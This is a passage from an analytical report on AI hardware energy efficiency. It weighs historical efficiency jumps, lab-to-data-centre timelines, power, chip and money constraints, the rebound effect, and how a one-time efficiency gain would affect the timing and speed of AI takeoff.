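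Sparsity reduces the number of operations, on-chip memory reduces the energy per bit, and processing tokens in blocks lets several tokens share each weight. These savings could multiply together, but the study calculates them from assumptions about the hardware rather than measuring them on a chip. Mixture-of-experts models already provide part of the benefit of sparsity on GPUs. DeepSeek R1, for example, uses less than 6% of its weights for each token. A model with finer-grained sparsity would therefore have to beat a mixture-of-experts model, not just a dense one.

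### A 2,000-fold gain on a small task

Some of the largest claims for brain-inspired hardware come from very small tasks. Loughborough University's *Brain-inspired chip* (2026) describes a memristor made from a thin film of niobium oxide full of random pores. The pores create many electrical paths, which respond to the latest input and to traces of earlier inputs. An ordinary computer then trains a simple linear model to make predictions from the device's output. This method, called reservoir computing, avoids training the complicated part of the network.

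The researchers used the device to predict the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. It also recognised simple pixelated digits and performed basic logic operations. The 2,000-fold figure is for energy use relative to a standard software method for predicting a time series, and the researchers say the gain varies with the task.

A ratio this large can come mostly from an inefficient baseline, as in the gain-cell comparison with an H100. On a tiny problem, a conventional computer can use far more energy on overheads than on the arithmetic. A processor designed for this one task would be a fairer baseline.

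The device's random paths also can't store the billions of trained weights that a language model needs. The device could be useful in a battery-powered sensor that predicts a simple signal. But AI data centres use almost none of their power on that kind of work, so even a 2,000-fold energy saving on it would barely change their total computation.

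## Whether efficiency could jump suddenly

A sudden tenfold gain in the efficiency of the world's AI hardware is unlikely, with perhaps a 5% chance over the next ten years. Bitcoin mining went through a larger jump in 2013 and 2014, and Google achieved one in a single product in 2015. In both cases, specialised chips replaced hardware designed for other work, but today's AI chips are already specialised. New designs also take years to get from the laboratory to data centres, and ordinary chips keep improving in the meantime.

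### What counts as a jump

A jump here means deployed systems do at least ten times as much computation per joule within about two years. At the recent rate of 40% a year, efficiency only doubles in two years, and a tenfold gain takes nearly seven years.

A sudden efficiency gain changes how much computation the world gets from its power supply only if it reaches the installed fleet, meaning all the AI chips in use. A laboratory device can improve a thousandfold without providing any more computation, and a product can improve tenfold while most data centres still run older chips.

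### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance came. Twelve trends (32%) had at least one advance that was clearly more than 100 years ahead. On average, such advances occurred about once per thousand years of a trend.

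The 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts started from about ninety changes that had been suggested as possibly sudden. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. It guesses that about four of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which again gives a rate of roughly 0.1% a year.

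These rates are hard to apply to chips. A hundred years of progress at 40% a year would multiply efficiency by 4 × 10^14, far above even Forethought's ceiling. A tenfold gain in two years would put chips only about five years ahead of trend, short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Smaller jumps should be more common than huge ones, although Grace (2020) counted only five clear jumps of ten to 100 years and ten larger ones. People who suggest examples probably remember the most dramatic ones.

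Technologies that were already improving quickly rarely jumped far ahead of trend. AI Impacts found no advance more than ten years ahead of trend in telecommunications capacity, chess programs or particle accelerators. When a technology improves quickly, getting ten years ahead requires a large gain, which for AI chips would be a factor of 29.

A sudden advance in the laboratory can also have little effect on the technology people use. In 1987, physicists found a material that becomes superconducting at a much higher temperature than any known before. AI Impacts counts this discovery as 140 years of progress at once. Most hospital MRI scanners still use older superconductors that must be kept colder.

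### Bitcoin's fleet-wide jump

Bitcoin miners compete to compute a fixed mathematical function, called a hash, as many times as possible. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most efficient mining machine at each date. The best machine used 9,351 joules per trillion hashes in January 2013 and 187 by September 2014, a 50-fold efficiency gain in 20 months.

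The whole fleet changed along with the best machine. Song and Aste estimate that the network's hash rate doubled every 38 days between early 2013 and early 2015. At that pace it grew 100-fold in about eight months, so machines more than eight months old could have done at most 1% of the work.

Much of the gain came from catching up with existing manufacturing technology. Miners had moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to reconfigurable chips, and they didn't get chips designed for hashing until 2013. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that the early ones used a 130-nanometre process, which was already old, so designers could gain a lot just by moving to newer processes. Once they had caught up, progress slowed sharply. From September 2014 to March 2020, efficiency rose by a factor of 6.2, or about 39% a year, which is almost exactly the recent rate for AI chips.

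It is also much easier to design specialised chips for hashing than for AI. The hash function never changes and needs almost no memory, so a chip can consist of many copies of one small circuit. An AI chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory and run models that didn't exist when engineers designed it.

Even in this favourable case, advertised machines were more efficient than those miners could buy. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) cites a machine offered for advance order and due that November that would use 350 joules per trillion hashes. The most efficient machine in Song and Aste's list at the end of 2013 used 1,250 joules, and none in the list used less than 350 until July 2014.

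### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that it would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It started a high-priority project to build a chip for running neural networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, tested, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, and that the chip's performance per watt was 30 to 80 times that of the GPU and CPU Google was using at the time.

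The gain for a whole server was smaller. A server with four TPUs had a power rating of 861 watts, while one with eight GPU chips had a rating of 1,838 watts. If each TPU was 15 times as fast as a GPU chip, the low end of the range Jouppi and colleagues report, the TPU server did 16 times as much work per joule. That still counts as a jump, and it didn't depend on better manufacturing, because both chips used a 28-nanometre process.

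Lower precision explains part of the gain. The TPU used 8-bit whole numbers, while the GPU used floating-point numbers and had no fast 8-bit mode. The GPU was also a weak baseline, since Google's limits on response time left much of it idle. The TPU could only run trained models, so Google kept buying GPUs for training. The world's AI fleet therefore improved much less than 16-fold.

### Jumps in GPUs

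GPUs replaced CPUs for neural networks after reports of very large gains. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* reported speeds up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. But when engineers optimised code for both processors, a GPU of that era was only about 2.5 times as fast on average across a range of parallel tasks.

Nvidia made one of the few early claims about energy. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes training a network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain* (Parrish) reports Nvidia's claim that three GPU servers could do the same job with a hundredth of the energy. Even if that was accurate, hardly any AI data centres existed yet, so there was little hardware to improve.

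Nvidia's GPUs later also jumped in efficiency, with peak FLOP/J rising about 15-fold in 19 months. Epoch AI lists the M40, released in November 2015, at 6.8 × 10^12 operations per second and the V100, released in June 2017, at 1.2 × 10^14, about 18 times as fast. The power rating rose only from 250 to 300 watts.

Most of this came from 16-bit numbers and from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. At ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 was only 2.3 times as fast. Engineers can't repeat either change on the same scale. Tensor cores already spread instruction overhead over many operations, and today's 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice before they reach one bit. If each halving gave a twofold gain, as going from 8 bits to 4 does on Rubin, the total gain would be fourfold.

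The largest single-generation gain in the chart from Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) is 5.9-fold, from the P100 to the V100, so no generation in this period reached tenfold.

The largest recent claims are for rack-scale systems. IT-Online reports Nvidia's claim that the GB300 rack delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) instead splits the 50 into a tenfold gain in speed per user and a fivefold gain in throughput per megawatt, which would make the energy gain only fivefold. A benchmark summary on SemiWiki gives Blackwell 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on the response time.

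| Case | Gain | Time | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin machines | 50x | 20 months | Best product, then the whole fleet |
| Google's first TPU | About 16x per server | One product generation | One company's hardware for running models |
| M40 to V100 | About 15x at peak | 19 months | One manufacturer's best chip |
| Hopper to GB300 | 5x or up to 50x | About three years | One product, mostly at high speeds |
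| OpenAI's computing | A little under 2x | Two years | One developer's whole fleet |

The last row comes from OpenAI's disclosures for 2023 to 2025. The energy efficiency of OpenAI's fleet improved at about the trend rate during the same years that Nvidia reported its largest rack-scale gains. Efficiency has jumped more than once in individual AI hardware products, but there is no sign yet of a jump across a large AI fleet.

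### From the laboratory to the data centre

A laboratory device has to go through several stages before it affects the fleet. Engineers design a full-size chip around it, with memory and network links, and check the design in simulation. A factory makes test chips, which takes several months per round, and the engineers fix any faults. If the device needs a new manufacturing process, the factory also has to learn to make billions of copies with very few defects. Packaging then joins the chip to its memory. Programmers write software for the chip, and customers order and install it.

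| Technology | Starting point | First large-scale use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | First images, mid-1980s | Mass production, about 2019 | Over 30 years |
| FinFET transistors | Berkeley's devices, late 1990s | Intel processors, 2012 | About 13 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Start of development, about 2008 | AMD graphics cards, 2015 | About 7 years |
| Google's first TPU | Start of the project, 2013 | Google's data centres, 2015 | 15 months |

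EUV lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, needed new light sources, mirrors and masks. The Dutch company ASML delivered test machines in 2006, but chipmakers took about 13 more years to begin mass production. High-bandwidth memory stacks ordinary memory chips on top of each other, so the main problems were connecting and packaging the layers. The TPU used an existing factory process and plugged into ordinary servers. New materials and machines seem to cause most of the delay.

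### A chip 100 times as efficient

Suppose a laboratory demonstrated a chip in December 2026 that performed 100 times as many operations per joule as Rubin. The dates below are rough estimates based on the technologies above. They allow more time for design than the TPU needed, because a modern accelerator is far more complicated.

| Stage | Existing factories | New materials |
|---|---|---|
| Factory can make the device reliably | Already possible | 2034 |
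| Full-size design finished | Mid-2028 | 2035 |
| Corrected test chips | Early 2029 | 2036 |
| Volume production, with software ready | Late 2029 | 2037 |
| A tenth of the world's AI computation | Mid-2030 | 2039 |

The chip for existing factories could be doing a tenth of the world's AI computation by early 2029 if everything went as well as it did for the TPU. The chip that needs new materials could take until the 2050s if it ran into as many problems as EUV did.

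A tenth of the computation is still far from a jump in the fleet. If the new chips draw a share s of all the power that accelerators use, and the rest are as efficient as Rubin, the accelerators' overall efficiency improves by:

fleet gain = 1 + 99s

When s is 0.11%, the new chips supply a tenth of the computation, but the fleet gain is only a factor of 1.1. A tenfold gain requires s to reach 9.1%, when the new chips supply 91% of the computation.

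The number of chips this takes depends on their speed. Suppose the world's AI data centres have a capacity of 50 gigawatts, of which 40% reaches the accelerators. If each new chip draws 2,300 watts and is 100 times as fast as Rubin, about 10,000 of them would supply a tenth of the computation, and 800,000 would give the tenfold gain. If each is only as fast as Rubin and draws 23 watts, those numbers rise to about 1 million and 80 million. The larger numbers are probably more realistic, because lowering the voltage makes chips slower, and a chip 100 times as fast would need memory 100 times as fast to supply it with data.

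Better accelerators alone can increase a data centre's computation per megawatt only a little more than twofold. A tenfold gain would also require servers and networks that use about a fifth as much energy for the same work.

Ordinary chips would keep improving before the chip made from new materials arrived. At 40% a year, they would be 3.2 times as efficient by mid-2030, cutting the new chip's advantage from 100-fold to about 31-fold. By 2039, the advantage would be only about 1.5-fold. If ordinary chips improved by only 15% a year, which the industry's roadmaps make plausible, the new chip would still be about 17 times as efficient in 2039. A jump from new materials therefore depends on progress in ordinary chips stalling first.

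### Chips and the models designed for them

Developers choose model designs that run well on the chips they have, so a new kind of chip starts at a disadvantage. Language models built for GPUs use large matrix multiplications and attention. Analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips handle some of these operations badly, so a test with standard models may understate what the chips could do with models designed for them.

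Redesigning the model could produce a much larger gain. Deep learning is a precedent, since neural networks became far more useful once researchers trained them on GPUs. The Loihi 2 language model, which has three-valued weights and no attention, is a small example of such a redesign.

The new model also has to compete with the best existing ones. A developer would have to do a large training run with an unfamiliar design for a chip that few people own, while chipmakers hesitate to build a chip that no leading model uses. Small trials cost less, but a design that works with 370 million weights may not work with a trillion.

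Models also change faster than hardware. In July 2016, two older kinds of neural network made up 90% of the work on Google's TPUs. In June 2017, the month Google presented its TPU paper, its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Later TPUs remained useful because transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A chip built around the details of the older networks would have lost most of its value. Markov writes that specialised chips in general often can't adapt to new algorithms.

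### How a jump could still happen

Markov cites specialised chips that made biomolecular simulation 100 times as fast and video decoding 500 times as efficient. But those gains were over general-purpose processors, and AI chips are already specialised. A comparable jump would have to come from using less energy per switching operation or moving much less data.

Money could speed up development. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts wartime radar as a discontinuity, partly because governments funded many teams at once. AI companies can do the same, and they can reserve factory space before a design is finished. But the chip industry already spends heavily on these problems, and extra money does less to shorten tests of whether a new material wears out. AI could shorten the design stage more easily than the factory stages.

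A software update could reach the whole fleet within weeks because it requires no new hardware. SemiAnalysis advertises a "100x performance improvement in 26 Days" in its tests of the model DeepSeek V4. Those tests began on the day the model was released, when the software for running it was new, so much of the gain probably came from fixing very slow early software. More mature software improves less. For example, TechBriefly reports that Nvidia's software doubled throughput per GPU at some speeds in about four months.

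Software also can't raise a chip's peak FLOP/J. It can only bring the chip closer to that peak or reduce the number of operations a task needs. In the earlier estimate for a typical chatbot reply, idle circuits and development energy together accounted for a factor of about 12, so keeping every circuit busy would improve efficiency by less than that. A larger jump would have to come from models that need fewer operations, which counts as software progress rather than hardware efficiency.

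### The chance of a jump

For new hardware to cause a fleet-wide jump by the end of 2036, four things would have to happen. The probabilities are judgments, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| By about 2032, someone demonstrates a chip at least 30 times as efficient that existing factories can make | 30% |
| Memory, servers and networks improve enough for a tenfold gain at the site | 40% |
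| Leading models run well on it | 60% |
| Manufacturers make enough chips to change the fleet within two years | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 4%. Allowing for software and unforeseen routes raises this to roughly 5%, though anything from 2% to 15% seems defensible. The 5% estimate is higher than the 1% per decade implied by the historical rate because a tenfold gain is much smaller than the discontinuities behind that rate. The chance before 2030 is probably below 1%, since a chip that isn't already well into development is very unlikely to reach most of the fleet by then.

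A tenfold jump in one accelerator that runs leading models is more likely, at about 20%, because it doesn't require better servers or mass production. All these estimates assume chip development takes about as long as it does now.

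## When more computation per joule means more computation

At a site that can't get more electricity, hardware ten times as efficient could allow ten times as much computation. A buyer short of money would get only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much, and a world short of chips might get no more. In late 2026, power, chips and money are all scarce somewhere, so the immediate gain would probably be well below tenfold.

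### Three limits

A developer's power, chips and money each set a limit on computation:

power limit = power × operations per joule

chip limit = number of chips × speed per chip

money limit = budget ÷ cost per operation

Whichever of power, money and chips allows the least computation sets the limit. Suppose a developer has enough power for 100 units of computation, enough money for 120 and enough chips for 150. It gets 100. If efficiency rises tenfold, the developer has enough power for 1,000 units but only enough money for about 120, so it gets about 20% more computation.

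Power and chips are linked, because a chip's speed is its power draw multiplied by its operations per joule. Engineers can use a tenfold efficiency gain to make a chip ten times as fast at the same power, or to keep its speed and cut its power to a tenth. The choice matters a great deal when power isn't the binding limit:

| Scarcest resource | Same speed, a tenth of the power | Ten times the speed, same power |
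|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 10x, with ten times as many chips | 10x, with the same number of chips |
| Chips | About 1x | Up to 10x |
| Money | 1.1–1.3x | Up to 10x, if each chip costs the same |

Nvidia has mostly chosen speed, so Rubin increases how much computation a developer can do with a limited number of chips as well as with limited power. Low-voltage and adiabatic circuits run slowly, so they are useful mainly to a developer with plenty of chips and too little power.

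### Short of power, short of chips

Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that each one costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, which comes to about $1.25 billion a year for the site. If new GPUs ran at the same speed on a tenth of the power, including the power for servers and cooling, the site could hold 400,000 of them. But they would cost roughly $10 billion a year, even after allowing for the lower power cost per GPU. A developer who could only double its spending would get a little over twice the computation and leave most of the site's power unused.

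If factories are already making all the chips they can, however, making those chips equally fast at a tenth of the power draw would cut the world's electricity use without adding any computation. Operators could use some of the spare power to run their chips faster, but speed would rise by much less than power, as with Rubin's higher power setting.

When chips are scarce, computing speed per wafer matters more than energy per operation. A design that needed twice as much silicon for the same speed would halve the computation that new chips could add, however little energy it used. Faster processors may not help much if memory is the scarce part, because the speed of text generation depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read the model's weights from memory.

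### Electricity's share of the cost

A buyer limited by money can save no more through efficiency than they spend on energy. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. Running continuously for five years at 700 watts, with about a fifth added for cooling, it would use about 37,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $3,000 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would therefore save 9% of the $33,000 total, and the same budget would buy 10% more computation.

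The share is similar in 2026. The table below uses the ownership costs from Ibarra and colleagues, which cover hardware, the building and electricity. It assumes the same electricity price, GPUs at full power all the time, and Epoch AI's estimate that a site draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use:

| GPU | Site power per GPU | Electricity per hour | Total cost per hour | Electricity's share |
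|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, at 1,200 watts | 2.9 kW | $0.23 | $1.84 | 13% |
| GB300, at 1,400 watts | 3.4 kW | $0.27 | $2.36 | 12% |
| Rubin, at 2,300 watts | 5.6 kW | $0.45 | $3.57 | 13% |

These shares are somewhat high because few sites run at full power all the time. Nvidia's specification allows only 2.5 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU and its share of the site. At that power, Rubin's electricity cost would fall to 20 cents an hour, or 6% of the total.

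More efficient hardware also needs fewer transformers, backup generators and cooling machines. The consultancy McKinsey expects the world to spend $6.7 trillion on AI and cloud computing from 2025 to 2030, according to the technology news site The Information. This includes $4.4 trillion for chips, servers and storage, $1 trillion for construction and land, and nearly $1 trillion, or about 15%, for electrical and mechanical equipment and fibre networks.

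That 15% probably overstates the saving, because power equipment lasts longer than chips. If the computing equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts 15, electrical and mechanical equipment falls to about 7% of the yearly cost. Together with electricity, it makes up 12% to 26% of the total cost, which is the share that efficiency could affect. A tenfold efficiency gain would remove nine-tenths of that share, so a fixed budget would buy 1.1 to 1.3 times as much computation.

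Larger savings have to come from making the chips cheaper or faster. At ordinary speeds, Rubin cuts the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.5, although it costs 1.9 times as much per hour, so each Rubin GPU must produce about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour. Higher throughput accounts for almost all of that saving, because even free electricity would have cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of only about 1.15.

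### The evidence that power is short

Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, now wait up to seven years for electricity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run all the chips they already own. This is the most direct evidence that power is the binding limit, at least for those companies, because a company short of chips wouldn't leave any switched off.

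Grids expand more slowly than data centres. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Data centers and AI*, reports from the IEA's November 2026 outlook that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long. The IEA expects data centres to add 120 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI servers. In several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak. Companies won't build all of them, but those they do build will still compete for connections. Morales concludes from the same outlook that the bottleneck is the grid, not AI chips.

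Power plants are also slow to build. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) say in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that their firm's forecast of American AI power demand, a rise from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to over 28 in 2026, proved very accurate. That growth averages more than 8 gigawatts a year, enough to absorb most of the new gas capacity. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest US grid, couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, according to the magazine Works in Progress.

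CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* makes the strongest claim, arguing that power supply now limits how quickly new AI computing can come online. Under its "Watt's Law", AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. It quotes the chip-equipment maker ASML, which told investors in 2024 that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". Watt's Law includes only the power limit, so it holds only while chips and money are easier to get than electricity. The paper's evidence is mostly about how scarce electricity is, which doesn't establish whether chips are scarcer.

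Nvidia also presents power as the main constraint, and it led with tokens per megawatt when it promoted Rubin. It has a commercial reason to do this, because its newest GPUs are expensive and their advantage per megawatt is larger than their advantage per dollar. But Nvidia also raised Rubin's power rating, giving up efficiency for speed, which would be odd if most customers cared only about operations per joule.

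### The evidence that power can grow

Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost figures above support this. If electricity is 6% to 13% of the total cost, paying three times the usual price for it would raise a developer's total cost by only 12% to 26%.

Waiting for power is much more expensive than paying a high price for it. The 40,000 Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site cost about $100 million a month even when idle. Paying 24 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of eight would add about $12 million a month. A developer who already has the chips would therefore rather pay for expensive power than wait. In Memphis, xAI did this by renting gas generators small enough to move by road, whose electricity costs far more than a large power station's.

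Other companies are now doing the same on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed contracts this year for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron. Google is installing 930 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines at one campus and plans 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming.

On-site power is also limited. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that a site needs 30% to 70% more gas-fired capacity than its demand, to cope with breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers can't keep up. The IEA found that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, which would help but is much less than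 the 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity it forecasts. Gas also matters for sites that use the grid. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030.

Better rules could make some more power available without new power plants. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, according to Epoch AI, while air conditioning uses 12%. The difficulty is delivering large amounts of power to one place at the hours when everyone else needs it. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* finds that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, and that better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term. The queues include wind farms,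 solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so some of the waiting projects would add supply.

### How quickly power has grown

So far, the power going to the largest sites has kept growing very fast. Epoch AI found that the record for computing equipment power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to a separate Epoch AI series.

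Power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold in a year, and computation that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. Efficiency must have supplied the remaining factor of 1.43, close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI finds for individual chips. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for 70% of the growth in computation and better efficiency for 30%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined more than 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Power growth sped up after 2024, which suggests that a power shortage had not already stopped the leaders from expanding.

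Record sites overstate the industry's growth because companies are concentrating more of their chips in a few places. The IEA estimates that AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Power can grow quickly and still be the binding limit, for example if it doubles every ten months when chips and money would have allowed it to double every six.

### Shortages of chips, memory and money

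Chip production has bottlenecks too. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Its November outlook also reports shortages of chip packaging. Until manufacturers expand production, processors that use less energy won't increase the number of finished accelerators.

Data centre expansion is becoming harder to finance as spending grows. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. It says the companies can no longer pay for data centres from their own resources alone, so expansion depends on lenders and investors. If investors lost confidence, money could become the binding limit within months, and more efficient chips would then do little more than lower electricity bills.

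Reports of idle chips and of a chip shortage can both be true. A cloud company in Virginia may own chips it lacks the power to run, while a start-up in Texas has power but can't buy chips. Companies also plan their chips, power and funding together. They order enough chips for the power they expect to have and borrow enough to pay for both, so the three limits tend to stay close together.

A sudden improvement in only one of them therefore adds little computation at first. Suppose a fifth of the world's AI chips were waiting for electricity. Making every chip ten times as efficient would let them all run, raising total computation by 25%. Making them a hundred times as efficient would also raise it by only 25%, because no idle chips would remain. The rest of the gain would arrive only as factories made more chips and investors paid for them.

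On the evidence from late 2026, power is probably the tightest limit at many large American sites, while memory and packaging limit global accelerator production until at least the end of 2027. After that, power could become the main limit worldwide, because memory factories may expand faster than grids. Efficiency would then matter more, because a site that has to wait five years for a larger grid connection can replace its chips in the meantime. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the newest chips at the end of that wait would be 5.4 times as efficient as the newest chips at the start.

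### Why efficiency hasn't reduced energy use

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels part of the expected energy saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Total energy use depends on which grows faster:

change in energy use = change in computation ÷ change in efficiency

If efficiency rises tenfold and people use five times as much computation, energy use halves. If they use 15 times as much, energy use rises by half.

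AI has so far followed the second pattern. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as better chips. Electricity use by AI data centres still rose 50% in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, that rise would have required 15 times as many tasks.

The major model providers reported about three times as many active users, and the mix of uses changed as many users moved to heavier work. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Simple replies now add little to the total. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Cheaper computation made the heavier uses affordable, but efficiency didn't cause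 all of the growth, because better models and large investments would have increased demand anyway.

The size of the rebound after a new efficiency gain depends on what limits computation. If power is short and chips are available, the rebound is complete. Operators use the freed power to run more chips, so the site draws as much electricity as before and computation rises in proportion to the efficiency gain. If money is short, the rebound should be small. A tenfold efficiency gain that did not change chip prices would cut the cost of computation by about a quarter at most, and buyers would have to use ten times as much computation in response for energy use to stay level. The large rebound of recent years happened because computation became much cheaper overall, mainly through better software and faster chips.

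Forecasters expect data centres' total electricity use to keep rising. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA's November outlook projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies. The IEA had earlier projected 950, up from 485 in 2025. It expected consumption by AI data centres to triple over those five years, growing about 25% a year. That is half the 2025 rate, partly because the IEA expects bottlenecks to hold back growth.

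Efficiency would then matter more than it has so far. Three times the electricity and 5.4 times the efficiency would give about 16 times as much AI computation in 2030 as in 2025, if chip production and budgets kept up. If efficiency stopped improving, tripling the electricity would only triple the computation.

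## What a one-time efficiency gain does to takeoff speed

A tenfold increase in computation is equivalent to roughly 5 to 20 months of AI progress at recent rates. An efficiency gain of that size that reaches data centres before takeoff makes takeoff start about that much earlier. A gain during takeoff could shorten it, but only if factories are already making the new chips when takeoff begins. If software improvements drive most of the takeoff and then reach their limit, better hardware raises the level AI can reach afterwards.

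### From a gain to months

A one-time gain is worth the time that effective compute would otherwise take to grow by the same factor:

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Forethought estimated in 2025 that effective compute was doubling about every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold efficiency gain, if fully used, is equivalent to about ten months of growth at that rate, and a 100-fold gain to about 20 months. Hardware efficiency has recently improved by 40% a year, which accounts for only about an eighth of the annual doublings in effective compute, even where power is the main limit.

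Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. Each dollar also buys about 30% more operations every year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Software progress is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that, apart from the switch to transformers, core training algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for models catching up to a level others have already reached.

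| Spending and software growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | 10x gain | 100x gain | Share from 40% efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending 3x, software 1.3x | 5x | 17 months | 34 months | 21% |
| Forethought's 2025 estimate | 16x | 10 months | 20 months | 12% |
| Spending 3x, software 6x | 23x | 9 months | 18 months | 11% |
| Spending 4x, software 6x | 31x | 8 months | 16 months | 10% |
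| Spending 4x, software 60x | 312x | 5 months | 10 months | 6% |

The middle rows are the most credible. The 1.3x figure is too low because it leaves out better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The 60x figure is too high for the leading models because other developers can catch up with little compute by training small models on the output of larger ones.

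Some efficiency gains count as both software and hardware progress. For example, when a new chip supports 4-bit numbers, programmers have to adapt their training methods to use them. If a developer counts the resulting saving as better software and an outside analyst counts it as better hardware, multiplying the two estimates counts it twice.

Few efficiency gains would deliver a tenfold increase in computation. Better accelerators alone could roughly double the output of a site short of power, which is worth three months at Forethought's rate. A buyer short of money would get 1.1 to 1.3 times as much computation from a tenfold efficiency gain, worth between 12 days and five weeks. Using all of the roughly 300-fold headroom in ordinary 4-bit chips would be worth about two years.

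Forethought also equates six orders of magnitude of effective compute with about two capability jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so a tenfold gain is about a third of a jump.

### Before, during and after takeoff

If a tenfold efficiency gain spread through the world's data centres before takeoff, takeoff would start about ten months sooner. Developers would begin it with more hardware and less refined software than they would otherwise have had. That would leave more easy software improvements to make during takeoff, so takeoff might also run slightly faster. Governments and safety researchers would have about ten months less to prepare.

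Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% automation takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which would take 40 months at 16-fold growth a year. A tenfold efficiency gain during that period would provide one of those orders of magnitude and save ten months. But the saving shrinks as progress speeds up. If effective compute were doubling every month, a tenfold gain would save just over three months. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about one doubling a day, and at that pace the gain would save about three days.

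This arithmetic leaves out the effect on research, which could be larger once AIs do much of the research. A developer could use the extra computation to run ten times as many AI researchers. They wouldn't necessarily make progress ten times as fast, because researchers duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others. If the rate of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many would make progress about 3.2 times as fast.

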